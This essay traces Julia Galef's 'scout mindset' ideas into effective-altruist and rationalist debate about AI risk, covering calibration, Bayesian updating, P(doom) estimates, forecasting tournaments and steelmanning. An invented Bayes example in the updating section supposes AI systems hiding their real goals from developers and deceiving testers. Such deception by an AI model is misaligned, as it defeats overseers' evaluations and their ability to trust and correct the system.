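# Julia Galef's influence on how rationalists and effective altruists argue about AI risk

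## Who Julia Galef is and how her vocabulary entered effective altruism

Julia Galef is an American writer and podcaster who focuses on how people reason and why they often do it badly. Her book *The Scout Mindset* (2021) gave effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities, a shared name for honest thinking. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. The rationalist community, centred on the web forum LessWrong and related blogs and organisations, studies and practises better reasoning. Both communities focus heavily on AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Nobody can settle that question by waiting to see what happens, so how people argue about it matters a lot.

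### Career

Galef studied statistics at Columbia University, worked as a research assistant to social scientists and dropped out of a PhD in economics after a year. She left partly because of the quality of the research. She told Wiblin (2017), in *Julia Galef on making humanity more rational, what EA does wrong*, about a professor who had run small surveys in advance to find the question wording most likely to produce the desired result, and who saw nothing wrong with this. She then worked for some years as a freelance journalist, for a while covering urban design.

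In 2010 Galef launched the podcast *Rationally Speaking* with the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci. She hosted it alone from 2015 until the last episode in December 2021, and by 2017 a typical episode had about 35,000 listeners. Her guests included several people important to EA, including the philosophers Peter Singer and Toby Ord. On the *Projects* page of her website, she described her goal as "collaborative debate", in which two people try to work out a complex question together instead of trying to win.

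She moved from New York to Berkeley in 2012 to help found the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills in multi-day workshops. Her co-founders were Anna Salamon, Andrew Critch and Michael Smith. Wallace (2021), in *58 minutes with … Julia Galef*, mentions two of the techniques: "goal factoring", or breaking a goal into smaller pieces, and "paired debugging", in which two people look for each other's blind spots. CFAR held about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020, but the evidence that they improved anyone's judgment is thin. CFAR ran a randomised trial with 50 participants and found less neuroticism and more self-efficacy among those who attended, but it relied on surveys of the participants and their loved ones, and neither trait is the same as accuracy. Galef told Wiblin she guessed that research on improving judgment was perhaps a tenth the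 size of research on its flaws, and that most of it tested only whether people warned of a bias still showed it in the laboratory that day.

Galef left CFAR in 2016 because she felt her work there was accomplishing less than she wanted, and she spent the next five years on the book. She had already presented its central image in a February 2016 TEDx talk, Galef (2016), *Why you think you're right*, which has since had about eight million views on TED's website. In the transcript, Amara's *Why you think you're right*, Galef begins by asking the audience to imagine being a soldier in the heat of battle, acting on reflexes that protect their own side, and then to imagine being a scout, whose job is neither to attack nor to defend.

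### The argument of *The Scout Mindset*

Galef uses "scout mindset" to mean the motivation "to see things as they are", even when one wishes they were different. Its opposite, soldier mindset, is reasoning as though one had to defend what one already believes, or wants to believe, against any evidence that threatens it. The term "soldier mindset" is Galef's own (she called it "my term" in a 2021 interview for MBS.works), but psychology has an older name for the phenomenon, motivated reasoning.

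It works through a double standard that people don't notice they are applying. They ask "can I believe it?" about a welcome claim, looking for a reason to accept it, but "must I believe it?" about an unwelcome one, looking for a reason to reject it. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich framed the contrast this way before Galef did. Someone who hopes that AI will turn out harmless may ask the first question of a reassuring paper and the second of an alarming one, and feel objective about both, whereas a scout would ask whether each paper is true.

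Galef's favourite example of a scout is Georges Picquart, the French officer who found that the army had wrongly convicted Alfred Dreyfus of treason. Picquart was prejudiced against Dreyfus and under pressure to drop the matter, but he still worked to clear him.

*Outline of Galef's "Scout Mindset"* (Bensinger, 2021) reports Galef's view that people don't all adopt scout mindset, even though scouts see better, because soldier mindset meets emotional and social needs. Emotionally, it protects self-esteem, keeps up morale for hard tasks, and gives comfort by keeping unpleasant feelings away. Pessimism can comfort people as well as optimism can, since there is no point in worrying if there is no hope. Socially, people convince themselves so that they can persuade others, pick beliefs that make them look good, and believe what their group believes in order to belong to it. A researcher has a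 social reason to expect AI to end in catastrophe if all their friends expect it, and to dismiss the idea if all their friends laugh at it. Galef does not expect lessons in critical thinking to change much, because people reason like soldiers to protect things they care about, and learning a list of fallacies does not protect those things.

Galef thinks people make a bad trade when they deceive themselves a little to be happy and popular, even if they expect it not to seriously damage their judgment, because they misjudge both what they gain and what they lose. They give too much weight to the immediate rewards of self-deception and too little to its later harms. They also undervalue the habit that each small act of scouting builds, because the habit is abstract. One false belief tends to require others to support it, in ways that are delayed and hard to predict. People also overestimate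 how much others will punish them for honesty. Galef adds an evolutionary argument that human instincts formed in a world with far fewer options, where an accurate picture of one's situation was less useful than it is now. This argument is the most speculative, but her case can stand without it.

Much of the rest of the book is practical. Because motivated reasoning feels like ordinary reasoning, Galef recommends that people ask how they would have judged something if their motives had been different. In the "selective skeptic test", they ask how credible a piece of evidence would seem if it supported the other side. In the "conformity test", they ask whether they would keep a view if others dropped it. Other tests check for double standards and attachment to the status quo, or help people see their own situation as an outsider would. The tests can show that a judgment changed when something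 irrelevant did, but they can't show what is true.

She is also strict about who counts as a scout. Feeling objective is no evidence, and neither is being clever or well informed, since on charged questions people who learn more often become more polarised. What counts is conduct that a person can point to:

- telling other people when they turn out to have been right
- acting on criticism, or rewarding a critic
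- proving oneself wrong
- deciding in advance what will count as success or failure
- being able to name thoughtful people who disagree with one's beliefs or choices
- catching oneself in soldier mindset

Galef gives the last item the most weight. Motivated reasoning is the natural state, so people who never notice it in themselves are probably failing to see it. However, she doesn't insist that others adopt scout mindset before she talks with them. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking suggested that the first job in a disagreement is to get the other person into scout mindset, Galef replied that this might be asking too much of everyone she disagrees with.

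Reviews of the book were mostly favorable. William MacAskill, a founder of EA, called it wonderful and said he tries to aspire to its way of reasoning. The psychologist Benjamin Lovett found the two mindsets a useful framework for his own profession but thought Galef's claim that scouts make more effective advocates was true only some of the time. The same doubt arises when people who fear AI ask whether they should campaign against it.

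### From a talk to a core principle

In 2017, before she had finished her book, Galef told Wiblin why she was writing one. She said a book with a title gives people a "handle" for an idea, so that even those who haven't read it can talk about the thesis, and she gave *Guns, Germs, and Steel* as an example. "Scout mindset" later became this kind of handle in EA.

The term "scout mindset" reached EA before Galef's book did. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, hosts her talk *Why scout mindset is crucial to good judgment*, which is built on the Dreyfus case. The page is undated, but according to its biographical note she had hosted a podcast for six years, which puts it at about 2016. In August 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, posted a chapter-by-chapter outline of the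 book with a recommendation at the top. He called it "straightforwardly the #1 book" for recruiting people to EA, though he knew that it hardly discusses EA. He expected EA to be healthier and to do more good in five years if newcomers started with Galef than if they started with *The Precipice*, Ord's book on existential risk, or *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's on effective giving. Nobody has tested that prediction, and it is hard to see how anyone could. For rationalists he still preferred the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, with Galef as a supplement.

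Galef's ideas then entered EA's teaching material. On 27 July 2022, the account that publishes the movement's introductory course posted her TED talk to the Forum, as EA Handbook (2022), *Why you think you're right*. The course's first chapter, *The effectiveness mindset*, says that finding the best ways to help "requires a 'scout mindset'" and includes a unit on the subject. People who join EA through the course therefore encounter Galef's phrase in about the first week, alongside scope sensitivity, the idea that helping more people matters more.

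The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences and the Forum, also includes scout mindset among the four most central principles in its *Core EA principles*, alongside scope sensitivity, impartiality and recognition of tradeoffs. CEA explains scout mindset as working together to find the truth "rather than trying to defend our own ideas".

James Herbert, a member of the EA community, noticed that the introductory essay on effectivealtruism.org had also changed. It used to list prioritisation, impartial altruism, open truthseeking and a collaborative spirit, but now gave CEA's four. Herbert thought it odd that nobody had announced this. A CEA employee explained that staff had matched the essay to a list that had long been on CEA's own site, and restored a paragraph on collaboration that had been dropped by mistake. Herbert on balance preferred the old list,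 partly because it had less jargon. Another commenter was glad to see "truthseeking" go, saying that nobody had ever defined it and that people mostly used it to accuse each other of lacking it.

Nearly everything that the Centre for Effective Altruism now files under scout mindset was already in its 2017 statement of principles, four years before Galef's book. Under the heading "Scientific Mindset", *What is effective altruism?* commits the movement to avoiding overconfidence, seeking "informed critiques of our own views" and taking other points of view seriously. Under "Openness", it promises to change beliefs and actions when good arguments or evidence require it. Eleven organisations endorsed the text, including the Future of Life Institute, and so did Nate Soares of MIRI.

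So Galef gave a new name to a commitment that effective altruists already had. I think the new name still added something. The 2017 text describes what a careful person does, whereas "scout mindset" describes what that person wants, and it has a named opposite. An effective altruist can now say "I was in soldier mindset" about last night's argument, which is easier than admitting that the argument wasn't scientific enough. Lists of principles don't show whether effective altruists defend their own ideas less than they did in 2017.

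### Where the techniques came from

Most of the tools in the book are older too, and Galef openly borrows them. The advice to revise one's views often and in small steps comes from research on forecasting, mainly Philip Tetlock's studies of "superforecasters", unusually accurate amateur predictors. Galef told Wiblin that Jason Matheny of IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, had funded that work before it became the book *Superforecasting*. Bensinger notes that the evolutionary psychologist Robert Kurzban is her source for comparing the mind to a company in which a press secretary makes claims and a board of directors makes bets.

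The economist Bryan Caplan, three times a guest on *Rationally Speaking*, coined the "ideological Turing test" in 2011. To pass it, a person must explain a view so well that others cannot tell them from someone who holds it. Caplan also coined "rational irrationality", the idea that people indulge in false beliefs when doing so does them little harm. The show notes to an interview by Jordan Harbinger list the two phrases side by side. Galef took up the question of whether such irrationality is rational but disagreed with Caplan's answer. Her case against soldier mindset is largely that this irrationality is not so rational.

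CFAR developed the "double crux", a procedure in which two people search for a belief that would change both their minds if it turned out differently. Galef was president of CFAR for its first four years, but in the interview with Wiblin she credits the technique to the organisation rather than to herself. Other habits have no single inventor, such as asking what would change one's mind or labelling a piece of writing with how sure its author is. Galef told Wiblin that these were "pretty distinctive" of the EA and rationalist communities. The book's chapter on leaning in to confusion also has a forerunner in Yudkowsky's LessWrong essays, where he taught readers to treat their own confusion as a clue that one of their beliefs is false.

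Galef's own contributions are the names "scout mindset" and "soldier mindset", the argument about why people overvalue soldier mindset, and the decision to start from motives and feelings, where earlier writers had started from a list of biases.

### Links to AI organisations

Galef has worked close to people who are worried about AI, though she has never been an AI researcher. CFAR began as a spin-off of MIRI, and in December 2016, the year Galef left, it announced that it would focus on the thinking skills of people trying to reduce existential risk from AI. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Galef quotes on her site, said in 2014 that CFAR had been "instrumental in the birth of the Future of Life Institute", the organisation he co-founded to study global catastrophic risks. In 2017, as a contractor for Open Philanthropy, a large EA funder, Galef hosted dinners where experts compared their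 views. One of her sample questions was whether superintelligent AI was on the horizon. She did not regard AI as her cause, but she told Wiblin that she might drop her work on reasoning and turn to a particular catastrophic risk if she came to think it was imminent and likely.

Another direct link is poorly documented. The author note from her American publisher, Penguin Random House's *Julia Galef*, lists her as "an advisor to OpenAI", the company behind ChatGPT. The British note, Hachette's *Julia Galef*, has the same text word for word and so adds no support. Neither note is dated, but the text is probably from 2021 or earlier, because both give the TED talk just over four million views, half its present count, and describe the podcast as still running. OpenAI does not seem to have confirmed the role publicly, and there is no record of what she advised on or for how long.

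Since the podcast ended, Galef appears to have said little or nothing in public about AI. In one of its last episodes, in December 2021, she talked with Ord about threats to humanity's survival. AI risk became a mainstream argument in the years after that, and other people brought her vocabulary into it without her involvement.

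## Stating probabilities and updating them in arguments about AI risk

Galef wants scouts to notice and state whether they feel 95%, 75% or 55% sure of something. A degree of belief stated as a probability is called a credence. The best-known credence in arguments about AI is P(doom), an informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Rationalists and effective altruists ask each other for their P(doom) at parties. Whether the answers mean anything depends on how people arrive at their numbers, how they revise them, and whether anyone can check them.

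### Calibration and the Brier score

A person is calibrated if about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. A single forecast cannot show whether someone is calibrated. If they give an event a 5% chance and it happens, they may have judged badly, or their estimate may have been reasonable and the unlikely outcome occurred.

Calibration alone is also not enough. Suppose a forecaster answers ten questions about AI, and seven of the ten events happen. If they said 70% every time, they were perfectly calibrated but gave no hint of which seven to expect. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, rewards both qualities. For each question, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the result. The score is the average over all *N* questions:

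Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. If seven of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each one a 70% chance scores (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. A forecaster who gave 90% to the seven events that happened and 10% to the three that did not scores 0.01.

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. He gives this as an example of forecasters underestimating AI. If an event happens after someone gave it a 5% chance, the forecast scores 0.95², or about 0.90. A 40% forecast would also have leaned the wrong way, but would have scored 0.36.

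### The equivalent bet test

Most people don't already have a probability in mind. With Galef's equivalent bet test, they can find one by choosing between two bets with the same prize.

Take someone who vaguely expects governments to step in on AI. They first need a question with a clear answer, such as whether the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by the end of 2030. Now they imagine a choice. They can have $1,000 if that happens, or $1,000 if they draw a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 50 of them red. If they would rather draw from the bag, their credence is below 50%. They cut the red balls to 20 and ask again. If they now prefer to bet on the governments, their credence is above 20%. They keep adjusting until they can't choose, say at 35 red balls, and 35% is their credence. (For comparison, the median expert gave 50% in the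 Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey by a group that studies how well people predict.)

The test works because betting makes people guess what is true instead of saying what sounds good. It works less well for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the $1,000, so the prize gives people little reason to prefer that bet.

### Updating by Bayes' rule

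Updating means changing a credence in response to evidence, usually by a small amount. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

A researcher gives 20% to the hypothesis that the next generation of AI systems will hide their real goals from their developers. A test then catches one of today's systems deceiving its testers. The researcher thinks this result had a 60% chance of turning up if the hypothesis is true and a 30% chance if it is false, since a system might deceive testers for duller reasons, such as copying a pattern in its training data. The new credence is

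(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.36 ≈ 33%.

The result was twice as likely if the hypothesis was true as if it was false, so the odds double from 1:4 to 1:2. If the researcher had thought the result equally likely either way, it would not have changed their estimate, however frightening it looked. If the test had found no deception, the same rule would have lowered their estimate to 12.5%.

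Galef would call the move from 20% to 33% an update rather than an admission of error. According to the *Outline of Galef's "Scout Mindset"*, she distinguishes "admitting a mistake" from "updating". People can be wrong about a fact without having reasoned badly, and she wants them to treat new information as an ordinary reason to change their beliefs, not a humbling one. This makes it easier to change one's mind in public, but people do still make mistakes. Galef also praises superforecasters for asking what a wrong forecast teaches them about their method, and that question would be pointless if every wrong forecast were just new information.

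### Why expected worry counts now

Before the test, the researcher in the example had a 36% chance of ending at 33% and a 64% chance of ending at 12.5%. The average of those two credences, weighted by their chances, is 20%, the researcher's starting credence. If a person's probabilities are consistent, their credence today equals the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted in the same way.

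The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that someone who expects to be more worried about AI later, on average, should be more worried now. He had noticed that many people became much more worried whenever a better model came out, even people who had expected better models. In his example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, which did not exist yet, will be "scary smart". They will put P(doom) at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't, so their P(doom) today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If they say 10% today because GPT-6 is far away and feels unreal, they are contradicting themselves.

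The rule holds only on average, so people can sometimes predict which way they will update, although people often think it forbids this. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election. They should expect to reach 100% after reading the newspaper, and that small, likely rise is balanced by the small chance of a fall to zero.

Some people who doubt that AI will cause a disaster should expect to grow more worried for a while. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which someone in a boat on a river is 80% sure there is a waterfall ahead. They think any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so they put their risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so a mile downstream. They expect to see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. Likewise, someone may think that artificial general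 intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can, will probably arrive and will probably be safe. Each year without a slowdown should worry them slightly more, but it should not raise their estimate of the risk to 50%.

A credence also has at most a 1 in *x* chance of ever growing *x* times larger. Someone whose P(doom) is 1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%. The same limit applies when people who are nearly certain of doom estimate how likely they are to become more hopeful.

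Carlsmith found that he had broken these rules himself. In a 2021 report he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI exists. He realised that he would be far more frightened than that if he were faced with it, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. He allows that new evidence may explain part of the change, but he thinks he may simply have been wrong, which in Galef's terms would be a mistake and not just an update. In that case, he thinks it is best to say "oops".

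The argument depends on trusting one's future feelings. A person with a phobia of flying knows they will expect a crash once they are on the plane, but they should not adopt that estimate on the ground. Carlsmith accepts this and says that whether to trust one's future feelings is a judgment call. He trusts his future self because that self will have seen more. A sceptic who thinks impressive demonstrations make people panic can consistently decline to trust theirs.

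### Public forecasts and changes of mind

P(doom) figures vary enormously. Toby Ord gave a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within about a century, whereas the philosopher David Thorstad has given 0.00002% by 2070, or one in five million. The figures differ partly because people are answering different questions. Ord counts any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, Carlsmith's report covered only the years to 2070, and other people mean literal extinction. Two people with different figures may not actually disagree if they haven't settled what counts as doom and by when.

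Forecasts with dates are easier to check, and several were publicly checked in 2026. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, included numerical predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, graded these in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they put it nearer 75%. Most people, however, had underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. He found that his own article of March 2025, which critics had accused of believing company hype, had also predicted slower progress than occurred.

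Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, offers a clean case of updating in Galef's sense. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says that they are now close, and names what changed, including their ability to solve important open problems in mathematics. He still thinks that his earlier claim was probably true when he made it. (He has been working with a company that builds AI forecasters.)

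AI's progress in mathematics also changed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, but his median date for full automation was 2040. Someone who heard only the median date would think Erdil was relaxed about the next few years, while the 20% alone might make him seem alarmist.

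### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to see whether such numbers converge when people argue about them ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, made up of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly on particular threats to humanity. They forecast on their own, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. The institute paid for accuracy and for persuading others. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, it also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

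| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). The experts' figure for AI comes from the Longterm Wiki, a reference site. The two groups differed more over AI than over any other threat. The institute reported that months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants.

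Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format in part. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, and then often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another had never had a conversation that changed their mind in a comment thread. About half the experts dropped out, against a fifth of the superforecasters. So the tournament is weak evidence that people can't persuade each other about AI at all. But one of its findings suggests a deeper obstacle. The participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. If both sides expect the same things to happen in the next few years, those events can't do much to bring them together. (The institute later ran a smaller adversarial collaboration with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk.)

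The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. By September 2025, the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had assigned a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, experts had assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes, and superforecasters 9.7%.

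The institute's data don't show that the experts were also right about extinction. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both had expected too much of green technology. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends. People's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Forecasters also don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in a survey on 2025 benchmarks was about right on two tests, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

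The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from nine months before, which asked panellists to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts moved up by 0.20 of a level, to 8.06, and superforecasters by 0.39, to 7.89. About three-quarters of those who answered both times stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. These are the small updates Galef recommends, and they narrowed the gap between the two groups. But people who have underestimated AI for years may need to make a large one.

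The panel's newest risk estimates, from May and June 2026, are for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly until 2030, the median expert puts the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If it progresses rapidly, so that AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the figure is 10%. These estimates aren't comparable to the tournament's 3%, which was an unconditional estimate for extinction.

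Small errors in wording can undermine even a careful survey. The LEAP survey asked what panellists would later judge to have happened, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticised the institute for treating this as a question about AI progress itself. The institute corrected its wording but said its main findings stood.

### Can anyone be calibrated about extinction?

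The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that these estimates have no sound basis. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from a tested theory. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither past cases nor such a theory, so in Narayanan and Kapoor's view their estimates are only personal judgments that look like measurements.

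Superforecasters earned their name on questions that resolve within a year or two. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert, in *David Thorstad*, an episode of their podcast, that he sees no reason to assume their skill carries over to humanity's long-term future. He adds that forecasts of extinction are "all over the place", as one would expect if they were mostly noise. Averaging them doesn't help, because when the true figure is tiny, a few people with high estimates pull the average up. The tournament's medians avoid that problem, but they don't show how widely the answers were spread.

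The record on ordinary questions is much better. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved forecasts, made hours to years ahead, which generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. That supports stating probabilities about the next AI model, but it doesn't extend to extinction forecasts, which are also hard to score. Nobody could score them after an extinction, and if humanity survives to 2100, a forecast of 3% will get a Brier score of 0.0009 and one of 0.38% will get about 0.00001. That difference is too small to show who judged better, although an eightfold difference in risk matters a great deal to policy.

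Defenders of P(doom) usually reply that people who avoid numbers are just as uncertain but harder to pin down. Someone who calls AI "a serious risk" might mean 1% or 40%. Galef made the same complaint to Wiblin about intelligence analysts, whose forecasts are often so "hedgy" that nobody can tell whether they were right. The argument is a good reply to people who think vague words are more modest. Carlsmith could find the flaw in his 5% only because he had written down 5% and 65%, which he could divide, rather than "unlikely" and "probable".

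It is a weaker answer to Thorstad, because he doesn't propose vaguer words. When uncertainty is deep, he prefers a range of probabilities, or planning methods that look for policies that do tolerably well across many possible futures. Governments and oil companies already use such methods. Someone who can't narrow the risk down is more honest giving a range from 0.01% to 10% than a bare 3%. Defenders can say that people who set budgets must still act on something, but those people often need to know only whether the risk is above a rough threshold.

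The way a question is asked can also change the probability people give. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of its employees thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, since the experts had mostly formed views already and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. Another commenter pointed out that even a much smaller effect could change the estimates drastically. A P(doom) is therefore a poor measurement of the danger, but it is useful as a statement of what someone thinks, which others can test against that person's other views.

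### Borrowed numbers and trust in explicit reasoning

Ten people's estimates of 10% are much less informative if nine of them got the figure from the tenth. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised this worry in 2020 in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. He recalled that around 2017 many effective altruists focused on the long-term future thought AI risk was very high and AGI perhaps only years away. Some wondered whether it was too late to start a PhD in machine learning. By 2020 the mood was calmer. He thought new evidence couldn't fully explain this, because many of the arguments that had changed people's minds could have been made a decade earlier. He suspected "too much epistemic deference", meaning that people had adopted the views of those they respected, though he said he was still confused about what had gone wrong.

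A colleague remembered instead that few people he knew had changed their views much, and that newcomers with other views had joined. But he agreed about the deference, and recalled people poring over cryptic second-hand remarks, such as a rumour that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", without knowing who these people were or how short their timelines were.

Deferring to someone who knows more is often sensible, and stating a number doesn't cause people to defer. But people can repeat a number more easily than the reasons for it. If people say how much of their estimate is their own, others can avoid counting the same opinion twice. The tournament had a version of this problem, since about 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The experts may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers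 would be.

Galef told Wiblin in 2017 that she had a broader worry that effective altruists and rationalists might be trusting explicit reasoning too much. She was talking about moral frameworks such as utilitarianism, not AI forecasts. Her example was someone who decides that breaking a promise is fine because the utilitarian sums favour it. She admired these communities for taking strange conclusions seriously, but thought that when a conclusion feels wrong, people should find out why before acting on it.

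The advice also applies to P(doom), where explicit reasoning and gut feeling can both be wrong. Carlsmith reached his 5% through explicit reasoning, and he saw the problem with it when he pictured how frightened he would actually be. His gut misled him in April 2023, when a paper about 25 AI characters living in a simulated town made him more inclined to believe that he lived in a simulation himself, though he had fully expected someone to build such a thing.

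## Representing opponents fairly and finding the source of a disagreement

Two people can give careful probabilities for an AI catastrophe while each answers an argument the other didn't make. Rationalists and effective altruists have several techniques for avoiding this. Steelmanning means answering the strongest version of an opposing argument that one can construct, even if the opponent didn't make it. The ideological Turing test is Caplan's challenge to describe a view as its believers would. A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change one's view of the larger question, and people using CFAR's double crux look for one they share. These techniques lead to quite different conversations, though people sometimes call them all "being charitable".

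### Applying the techniques to one dispute

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that superintelligent AI will wipe out humanity, partly because he doesn't think intelligence is a single quantity of power that rises from animals through people to machines. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that its knowledge of the world is limited to what observation and experiment can supply.

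If they steelman Pinker, they build the best version of his case. They might decide that an AI would need many skills at once to overpower humanity, including slow physical work such as running factories, so one serious weakness would give people time to stop it. That is a good argument, but it isn't in the passage. If they refuted it, Pinker could reasonably feel that nobody had answered what he wrote.

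They would have to leave out the factories to pass an ideological Turing test. They would also have to explain, in terms other sceptics would accept as their own, why "smarter" covers many separate abilities and why thinking harder can't replace an experiment. They would fail if they said Pinker believes AI will never improve.

A double crux takes both people. One candidate is whether an AI could learn enough to overpower humanity from existing data and simulations, without years of new experiments. If it could, Pinker might worry more, and if it couldn't, the other person might worry less. They might also discover that this isn't a crux for Pinker, because he would expect even a very knowledgeable AI to have no desire for power. (Whether intelligence brings such a desire is one of the topics of his podcast interview with Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*.)

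Galef recommends the ideological Turing test in her book. According to the *Outline of Galef's "Scout Mindset"*, she sees it as a test of emotions as well as knowledge, since people who are too attached to an identity find it hard not to caricature their opponents. The outline never mentions steelmanning, and there is no clear record of Galef promoting it, so it shouldn't be attributed to her.

She also warns that disagreements are hard to learn from even when both people are reasonable and sincere, partly because they misunderstand each other's views. A bad argument for a position can also make people dismiss a good one later. For example, someone who first heard about AI risk from a film about killer robots might dismiss a technical paper on it. And beliefs depend on each other, so a person often can't change one without changing several more.

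### The dispute over steelmanning

Bensinger (2022) argues in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* that steelmanning is useful for brainstorming but a poor default in arguments. What a person believes is a factual question, and someone who replaces that person's bad argument with a better one has stopped trying to answer it. Bensinger quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who disliked engaging with "steel-man" versions of his own arguments because they rarely resembled his views.

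In arguments about AI, replacing an opponent's argument with one that seems more plausible can change which precautions it supports. Suppose a researcher fears that training can't reliably give an AI the goals its makers intend. A critic finds this far-fetched and "improves" it into a worry that terrorists will misuse AI. The critic then supports strict controls on who may use the system, and thinks the two of them have found common ground. But those controls wouldn't help with the researcher's fear, which is about what the system would do even in its own developer's hands.

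Bensinger thinks "charity" is an even worse idea, because people use the word both for being friendly and for describing a view accurately. It also lets people easily avoid an argument by calling any criticism uncharitable without saying what the better interpretation would be.

Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, thinks Bensinger has it backwards. In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, Davis (2024) argues that he usually wants to know about the world, not someone else's picture of it. He couldn't pass an ideological Turing test for believers in extrasensory perception, and he doesn't think he needs to. He also thinks fewer critics would tell him about his mistakes if they first had to pass one for his views. When a criticism of his ideas is flawed, he wants to repair it, as programmers do with a colleague's suggestion, because the repaired version may expose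 a real weakness. He would save the ideological Turing test for people who keep distorting what he says. He admits that some people who think they are steelmanning an argument make it worse.

A commenter on Davis's post suggested steelmanning positions rather than people, and that distinction settles most of the dispute. Whether AI will cause extinction doesn't depend on what Pinker thinks, so a researcher studying that question should want the best objection, whoever made it, while someone replying to Pinker has to address what he believes.

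Critics of the AI safety community must also decide whose view to represent. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to, no single text" that unites the community. A critic can describe one worried researcher's view accurately and then hear from another that nobody believes it. It helps if critics name the person whose view they are describing.

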